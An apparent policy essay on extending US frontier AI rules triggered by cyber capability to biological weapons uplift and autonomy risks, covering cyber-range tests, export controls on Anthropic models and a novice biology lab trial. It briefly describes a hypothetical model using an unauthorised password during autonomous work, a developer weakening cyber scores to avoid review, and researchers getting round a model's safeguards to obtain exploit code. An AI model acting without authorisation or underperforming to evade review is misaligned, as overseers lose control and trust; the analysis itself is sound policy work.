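# Extending frontier AI regulation from cyber risk to autonomy and biological weapons uplift

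## What frontier AI rules try to prevent, and how a cyber test works

Frontier AI regulation covers the laws, government orders and company commitments that apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A model that drafts letters and writes software may also be able to find a way into a bank's network or explain why a laboratory culture keeps dying. Most AI law deals with products and how people use them, in areas such as privacy, discrimination and consumer protection, while frontier rules focus on the few abilities of the model itself that could cause harm on a very large scale.

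In June 2026 the United States government issued a rule of this kind, Executive Order 14409, which covers models based only on their skill at attacking computers. Officials and developers also worry about AI that helps people make biological weapons, and about AI that acts, or does AI research, with little human control. A rule written for hacking may not work for these other dangers. That depends largely on how each danger is tested. The tests for hacking are fairly mature, so they are a natural standard for judging the others.

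### Three dangers

The list of dangers goes back at least to October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023). The order defined a class of "dual-use" models by the serious risks they could pose, and gave three examples. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, power cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception.

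A cyberattack is the easiest of these to picture. A criminal gang that can't afford a skilled hacker could have a model break into a hospital's network overnight, then demand a ransom for the patient records.

In the case of biological weapons, someone with a year or two of college biology might try to grow a dangerous virus and get stuck, as beginners in laboratories do. A model that can identify what went wrong might help this person continue instead of giving up. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had, such as textbooks and search engines. A model that only repeats textbook material provides almost no uplift.

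Autonomy is linked to two separate risks. Suppose an AI company gives a model a week's work on the company's own training software, and nobody checks on it until the week is over. The model does the job well, but uses a password that nobody had authorised it to use. Autonomy in the strict sense is the capacity to carry out a week's work without help, which is not harmful in itself. But the work was AI research, and if models do enough of that, AI development speeds up. This is the first risk, AI research acceleration. The worry is that new abilities will arrive faster than safety testing or legislation can follow, and will arrive first inside the company, where outsiders see little. The second risk is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's authority and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Using the password is a small step towards this. If an engineer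 notices on Monday and changes the password, nobody has lost control, but the model has still acted without authorisation.

These things do not always occur together. A model may work alone for days and never overstep, while a much weaker one oversteps constantly. Rules and tests also define autonomy differently. The definition in Executive Order 14110 mentions only the evasion of human control. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body set up in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report sorts AISI's autonomy tests into basic precursor skills, simplified AI research, and simplified self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. OpenAI's safety framework, which sets out its thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards for each, has a category for AI self-improvement. A legislator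 who wants to "add autonomy" to a cyber rule therefore has to decide first what to add. METR, an independent evaluator, has measured how well models work alone and how fast AI research moves at one company, but neither measurement would help much in judging whether a model will overstep, as in the password example.

### The five parts of a regime

Whatever the danger, a working regime has five parts: a trigger, a test, a judge, a duty and enforcement. The trigger is the fact about a model or developer that makes the rule apply, such as a test score, the computing power used in training or the company's revenue. The test measures how dangerous the model is, and may also serve as the trigger. The judge of the result can be the developer, a government body or an outside evaluator. The duty is what the developer must then do, such as report, add safeguards or hold back a release. Enforcement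 is necessary because a developer that expects no penalty can treat the duty as advice.

A strong part of a regime can achieve little if another part is weak. This happens when only the developer sees the result of an excellent test, or when the conditions that would trigger a heavy fine are never met.

Executive Order 14110, for example, applied its reporting duties to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the strings of letters that describe DNA, RNA and proteins. Specialised biology models are much smaller than chatbots, so a single threshold would have missed them. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. But the order defined dual-use models by what they could do,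 and used computing power as a proxy because no agreed measure of ability was ready. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set better technical conditions.

The test was red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous behaviour. NIST, the US standards agency, was to write guidance for it. Until that guidance existed, companies had to give the government the results of any tests they had run on the three dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and self-replication. They also had to report their training plans and the security of the finished model. These duties rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order set no pass mark, and its reporting section required companies to report a bad result but not to do anything else about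 it.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *House Document 119-28* (2025) is the White House's formal notice to Congress.

### How hacking came to the front

The subject drew attention again on 7 April 2026, when the developer Anthropic launched an effort to secure important software with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The public could not use the model. More than 40 partners received it for defensive work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Project Glasswing* (2026), which also noted that Anthropic had not originally trained Mythos for security. If a model meant for general use can turn out to be skilled at hacking, a rule that covers only purpose-built hacking tools will not cover it.

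Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the case for holding the model back. The model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join. In October Anthropic divided access for security professionals into three tiers. Anthropic itself judged the model too dangerous for general release and decided how to restrict it.

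On 22 June, officials from the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called for urgent action against AI-assisted hacking, as Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) reported the same day. The officials thought AI could outpace current cybersecurity practice within months. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) traced the attention on the subject to Anthropic's April announcement. Executive Order 14409 also dates from June.

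### What happens in a cyber range

Governments could check Anthropic's claim independently because UK AISI had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

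Each puzzle tests one skill in isolation, but a real intrusion strings dozens of steps together. To test this, UK AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services that experts build. The testers give the model a starting point and a goal, then let it work without intervening. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a small company with about 20 machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the attack has 32 steps, which the designers grouped into nine milestones towards one fixed objective. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

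Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The range had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a foothold in them, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed on "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an industrial control system. The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos solved it in 3 of 10 attempts.

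UK AISI expected that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, so it built harder ones. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. It has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and the builders planted no way in. A failure could therefore have meant that no route existed, whereas on a range with a planted route it means the model missed one. A success on Zero Energy would show that the model had found a route the builders did not know about.

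To succeed, a model had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems and prove it by recovering one particular credential. It received no guidance beyond that objective. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the counts at 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

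The hacking test was also, to some extent, a test of autonomy in the strict sense, meaning the ability to work alone. Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools over many hours without human help, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Zorz lists many reasons for caution in applying these results to a real company, and most suggest that the range was easier to attack than a real company's network. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attacks. UK AISI had switched off one Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the most recent security updates. The network was small and, unusually for today, had no cloud services. The models also started with better access than the designers intended, because a configuration error let them reach protected internal systems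 without first compromising the outward-facing ones. However, the models might have performed better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide. UK AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker, so the figures cover only what a model can do alone.

UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, and warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance in public use. With safeguards on, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to get round the safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large difference for anyone estimating today's risk to the public, but roughly one request in twelve still gets through, and a determined attacker will try more than once.

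For someone designing a trigger, however, safeguards-off seems the right condition. Executive Order 14110 applied its definition to models even if users received them with safeguards in place. Safeguards can fail, or a thief can take the model without them. Users can also remove many of the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. UK AISI did not claim that the same gap would hold for the big jumps of spring 2026. If it does, a duty on the developer of a closed model gives defenders some months before open-weight models catch up.

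### Why a test like this suits regulation

For a government that wants to attach a legal duty to a result like UK AISI's, the most useful feature of a cyber range is that people can hardly dispute whether the model succeeded. The model either recovered the credential or did not, so no expert panel has to grade its work. Deciding how dangerous that makes the model still takes some judgement. For instance, a model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy looks a lot like the second condition. It is much weaker evidence of whether a model could break many real systems, and a developer's lawyer could dispute what counts as "hardened".

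Runs are also cheap. A dozen at the median price for GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000. AISI put the cost of a full-length run on The Last Ones at roughly $85 for two Claude models and $1.19 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repetition matters because a model's results vary between attempts. Mythos Preview would more likely than not have failed The Last Ones on a single attempt, and a regulator might have concluded that it could not complete it. Twelve successes in a row are much harder to attribute to luck, since a model with a true success rate of 80% would achieve them only about 7% of the time.

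Most of the effort in a cyber test goes into building the range. Zero Energy took experts five months to build, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, and the fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. UK AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A statute that named Zero Energy as its test would still catch dangerous models, but it could no longer rank the ones that pass. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes harder challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of those in the "Hard" tier, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the "Elite" tier above it. Models will presumably solve that tier too, so whoever runs a cyber trigger needs the authority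 and staff to keep replacing the test.

A cyber test score also depends on the software around the model and the budget for the test. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that cheap additional software around the models then closed the gap. On another test, The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached UK AISI's spending limit. A model that falls below a threshold in the spring may therefore pass it in the autumn without retraining, given better software and more money. A legal test would have to specify generous levels of both, or provide for testing the same model again.

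Finally, a cyber test doesn't require anyone to make something dangerous. The company in Zero Energy is fictional and has no customers, so a tester can let a model succeed completely without harming anyone. Some risk remains, because the models devised new techniques along the way and someone has to safeguard the records. But the test can run all the way to the outcome the rule is meant to prevent. No responsible tester could let a novice finish a biological weapon to see whether AI had helped, and AI research has no single endpoint, such as obtaining a credential, that marks success. The cases that follow will show how close tests of biology and autonomy can come to a clear result, cheaply enough to repeat, without creating the danger they are meant to measure.

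## Executive Order 14409: United States oversight triggered by cyber capability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns defence against hacking. For example, it requires federal agencies to secure their own networks and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches. The rest is mostly a passage on prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers and Section 3, which covers the models themselves in a few hundred words.

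### How Section 3 works

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a test and a procedure. The NSA is a military intelligence agency that also protects classified networks, and CISA runs cyber defence for most of the civilian government.

The test is a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. It is not entirely clear whether the director determines the threshold, which models are over it, or both, because the phrase "Such a determination" comes straight after the sentence about the threshold. Mingyan Liu,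 in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads it as both, and objects that one official then both writes and applies the standard. Developers receive the government's assessments only "as appropriate".

The procedure is a voluntary framework. A developer that joins can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

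Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October, and to everyone else in November. Government testers could have it from 1 September. That date depends on the October handover, since the access clause does not mention public release.

The clause also doesn't limit what the testers may look for. A model comes under the order because of its hacking skill, but once the government has access, Section 3 doesn't stop its experts from testing whether the model helps with biological weapons or can do AI research alone. Any limit would be in the framework, which has to set terms for confidentiality, intellectual property and "use".

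Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models, and the order contains no penalty. A developer can decline to join, or join and then release the model regardless of what the testers find. Section 3 therefore supplies three of the five parts of a working regime, a trigger, a test and a judge, but lacks a binding duty and enforcement.

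### The August framework

According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, a White House official said the agencies had completed the framework by the deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through the framework on 4 August with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The public has not seen the framework, although the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework itself. The official's explanation was that the White House doesn't have to broadcast everything that is unclassified.

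Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day, cites these people as saying that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present "national security risks". The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. It excludes open models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's employees have only limited access. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to release.

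The phrase "national security risks" could matter a great deal for biology. The order ties coverage to a cyber threshold, but a biological weapon is plainly a national security risk, so an official might read the August definition as including a model that helps to make one. The phrase might equally be loose shorthand for the cyber threshold, and only someone who has read the framework can tell which reading is right.

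The limit on employees' access is also unexpected. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that governance proposals often fail to cover internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without release. This provision does affect internal deployment, but only for a month at most, just before release, when engineers may already have been using the model for a long time. The preference for near-final versions makes sense for testing what users will get, because the safeguards are in place by then, but it is a poor choice for finding out what the model has been doing inside the company.

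The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Allied governments don't know whether they can be trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

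Classifying the benchmark is reasonable because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and the choice of tasks might reveal which attacks the government fears most. These reasons are harder to apply to definitions and deadlines. A small company that wasn't at the August meeting cannot tell whether its next model will count as covered. Some companies working with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to, and some feared that customers would move to closed models that appeared to have government approval.

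### Four invented models

The order is easiest to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that is excellent at hacking, biology and AI research. The chatbot passes the cyber threshold, the NSA director designates it, and if the developer cooperates, the government gets access to it for up to 30 days. Testers can then test its biological capabilities as well. In this case, the order works about as well as a voluntary order can, provided that the testers include biologists.

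A second company trains a model on genetic and protein data, as developers of specialised biology models do. The model scores close to zero on a cyber benchmark, but it gives real help to someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. Its developer may be willing to have the government examine it, and can ask whether it is covered, but the order does not cover it. The reported August definition might, depending on what "national security risks" means.

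A company might build a model to do its AI research and never intend to sell or share it. The NSA director could designate such a model, because a superb programmer probably passes the cyber threshold and the framework lets a developer ask about models "under development". But the government's access period counts back from a planned release to trusted partners, and this model has no release date. The company would start using it on its training software as soon as it was good enough. The model could then speed up AI development faster than anyone can check the results, or overstep its authority. Either would happen during internal use, and the order sets no date for the government to begin testing a model that is only used internally.

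The last case is a Chinese company that publishes the weights of a model as good at hacking as the best American one. The order doesn't mention nationality or openness, so as far as its text goes, the NSA could download the weights, run the benchmark and designate the model. Officials have already tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3. In July the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which included a test of turning a known vulnerability into a working attack. But designation would achieve very little, because once the weights are public there is no release to delay and no early access to arrange. The August framework reportedly excludes such models, although open-weight releases from China are among the ones that worry Washington most.

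### Can a cyber score stand in for the other dangers?

A supporter of the cyber trigger can reply that most important models are general-purpose and that their abilities tend to rise together. When developers improve a model's reasoning, tool use and ability to stay on task for hours, many skills improve at once. Mythos Preview became excellent at hacking without special training for it, and the models that broke into UK AISI's hardest cyber range formed and tested hypotheses, much as a researcher does.

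If that is right, a hacking test is an inexpensive way to get a clear warning of the whole group of dangers. When a model's score triggers oversight, the open wording of the access clause lets officials look for the other dangers too. A hacking score is also a better proxy than the computing-power thresholds of Executive Order 14110, since it at least measures something the model can do.

I think this is a reasonable argument for the general closed models, but it needs more than a correlation.

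Models' hacking and biology skills can improve together and still become dangerous at different times. Suppose three successive models score 40, 60 and 80 on the hacking benchmark, the threshold for oversight is 70, and their biology skills improve just as steadily. If the model that scores 60 can already help someone make a biological weapon, oversight starts one model too late. The real threshold is classified, so outsiders can't check whether it has this problem.

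A developer can also weaken a model's cyber skills without affecting its biology skills, by leaving security material out of the training data or training the model to be bad at hacking. It might do this for safety or to avoid the review. Biology capabilities may also advance on a different schedule from cyber capabilities. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, though many people are sceptical. A review triggered by cyber capability might miss such a sudden jump.

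Cyber capability is least reliable as a proxy for loss-of-control risk, because whether a model oversteps its instructions depends on what it tends to do as well as on what it can do. A model that is very good at hacking may still follow its instructions closely. Its cyber score gives some idea of how much damage it could cause if it didn't, but almost no indication of how likely that is.

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a more direct solution on the day of the order. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection by Rosen and O'Brien, Theo Bearman argues that designation should also take account of CBRN capabilities and "autonomous R&D acceleration", so that the government doesn't discover those risks only after they appear. Joe O'Brien wants the NSA to explicitly consider internal models, including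 ones that a company never means to release. O'Brien thinks companies keep such models to themselves because public release may carry too much risk of misuse and because the models are valuable for speeding up their own research.

These changes would cover the biology model and the research model from the invented cases, but not the foreign open-weight model. Each amendment would be short, but would need supporting procedures that the cyber rule already has. Someone would have to decide what biology score, or what amount of AI research, makes a model "covered". For an internal model, the 30 days would also need a different starting point, such as the day employees begin to use it.

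Bearman also doubts that 30 days is enough, since outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. IAPS proposes setting clear expectations for how companies will act on the findings before they pass a model on. This may be the most important addition, because a wider trigger achieves little if the developer can ignore the findings.

### Who has the expertise

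The agencies in charge have expertise in cybersecurity and finance. According to Horizon, an organisation that places technical specialists in government, the NSA has one of the deepest pools of federal cyber talent. The Treasury had little to do with AI policy until Mythos Preview raised fears for the financial system. CISA was on its third acting director in June and had lost about a third of its staff in a year. NIST, which houses CAISI, is only consulted.

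The order gives the Energy Department no task. This is an odd omission if the order is to be extended to biology, because three of the department's laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have classified facilities and deep knowledge of CBRN weapons. A companion memorandum on national security, NSPM-11, does give the department work on AI, such as supporting a plan to expand secure computing. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, named the department as one place that could evaluate CBRN risks from AI.

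Section 3 allows the lead agencies to coordinate with others "as appropriate", so an invitation would be enough to involve the laboratories in testing a covered model. It would not help with a biology model that never qualifies as covered.

CAISI has a separate arrangement that does include biology. On 5 May 2026, four weeks before the order, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

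NIST's page on CAISI now gives the centre a new name that includes "Super Intelligence". It says the centre's mandate is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Autonomy isn't named, though "such as" leaves room for it. CAISI can also draw on other agencies through the TRAINS taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the Energy Department, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health among the taskforce's members.

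CAISI is therefore the better body to approach about the biology model. But its agreements are also voluntary, and they have no equivalent of the covered-model designation. If a test produces a worrying result, CAISI discusses it with the developer, which may then change the product. A draft bill of 16 June from the House Science Committee (2026) would write voluntary agreements of this kind into law, covering cyber and CBRN risks in both classified and unclassified tests. This would give CAISI's work a firmer legal basis but would not require any developer to take part.

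The Federation of American Scientists' proposal addresses a different weakness, the lack of an outside check on the NSA. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, as independent assessors. These centres already have government contracts and secure facilities, and they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, as no such criteria are public at present.

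This would make the cyber designation more credible, but it would take longer. Biology would need different assessors, since the Federation of American Scientists picked these centres for their work in AI and cybersecurity. The weapons laboratories would be more natural candidates.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

The order gave the government no way to stop a release, but within two weeks the Commerce Department used another law to stop one. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code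 showing how to exploit one.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow way round the safeguards didn't justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry.

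Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that certain exports need a licence. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a general rule requires. Commerce had often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" essential to national security. The second is a regulation, section 744.22(b), that covers an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave this risk as the reason, naming China and Russia, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign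 military intelligence* (2026).

Both grounds are open to dispute. Nobody sent the model abroad; it stayed on servers while users typed questions into it. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that this would hardly have been necessary if the power already existed. Rozenshtein nevertheless found the legal theory at least plausible, particularly for the model's weights, and thought the facts were less clear than the theory. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

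David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June gave another reason for the lockdown: the government first needed time to harden its own national security systems. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. In its tests, all eight other models could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending itself, but its evidence is specific and easy for others to check. If it is correct, the Amazon report by itself gave no evidence that Fable differed from models already on the market.

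In a letter on 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them against a single standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. He said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

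The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on standards and releases. On 30 June the government lifted the remaining controls on both models, and Fable became available to the public again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

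### Could the same power cover biology or autonomy?

The legal fit may be better for biology. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. That category includes biological weapons. Commerce would still have to show that answering a question over the internet is an export, and the control would formally apply only to foreign users. An American novice working at home would lose access only if the developer, like Anthropic, could not tell foreign users from others and shut everyone out.

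Export controls are much harder to apply to autonomy risks. If a company uses a research model only internally, there may be no foreign customer and so no export. Commerce could restrict foreign employees' access to the model, because the rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Such an order would slow a laboratory down, perhaps severely, but American employees could keep using the model, and it could still do AI research or overstep its instructions. Rozenshtein adds that the order might also exclude some of the people best able to fix the problem.

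The Commerce Department can use this power within hours, which is valuable in an emergency, but only after it learns of a new danger. In June it learned of the risk from another company, after the model had been released. If it learned of a biological risk the same way, the model might already have helped someone develop a weapon.

### GPT-5.6 and the charge of "de facto licensing"

The government acted earlier with OpenAI, and without a formal order. The White House's cyber and science offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies on 26 June and released the model generally on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*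 (2026).

OpenAI had expected to release the model in stages, but not to have the government approve each customer. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and fell short of the company's own "critical" threshold for cyber. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step and said this kind of access process shouldn't become the long-term default. Axios noted in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the classified benchmark was not yet required to exist.

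In practice, then, the trigger was a comparison with an earlier model that had already alarmed officials. They could use the same method for biology once a model had worried them enough to serve as the reference. The comparison is quick and needs no agreed scale, but developers cannot tell how closely a model must resemble the reference to trigger oversight.

Adam Conner makes the main criticism of this system in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He argues that the government now decides what standard a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that Anthropic's treatment shows other companies what can happen if they resist. He calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and worries that an administration could use it to reward friends and punish critics. People on both sides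 of politics have made this complaint. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also described a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's rules.

Kessler came closest to an official reply in July. Asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler said companies now know that the export-control bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. This is a weak defence of the word "voluntary" because it describes a penalty for staying out. Kessler also told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

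For 18 days, the June controls required Anthropic to have a licence. On a strict reading, this did not contradict the order's promise not to create a licence, although Conner thinks it did. Section 3(c) limits only what Section 3 authorises, and Section 5 preserves federal agencies' existing legal powers, including the power to require export licences.

Under an ordinary licensing system, a company would at least know the standard, how to apply, how long the decision takes and where to appeal. Several critics would accept a government power to block a release if it came with rules like these. Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power with disclosure and court review, and Anthropic has asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to run the process.

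The threat of export controls gives the voluntary framework some force against American companies that serve closed models from their own computers, but none against foreign open-weight models. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can practically contain the global spread of weights after a developer has published them.

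## A laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices do biology

To add biology to a rule like Executive Order 14409, officials would need a way to tell whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The most direct safe test is to put beginners in a laboratory with harmless materials, give half of them AI, and count how many succeed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial with 153 people, the largest of its kind so far. Earlier laboratory studies were either short or had ten or fewer participants.

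### How the trial worked

The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in the Internet group could use online resources such as Google, YouTube and textbooks, but not AI. The 77 people in the AI group could use the same resources plus the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

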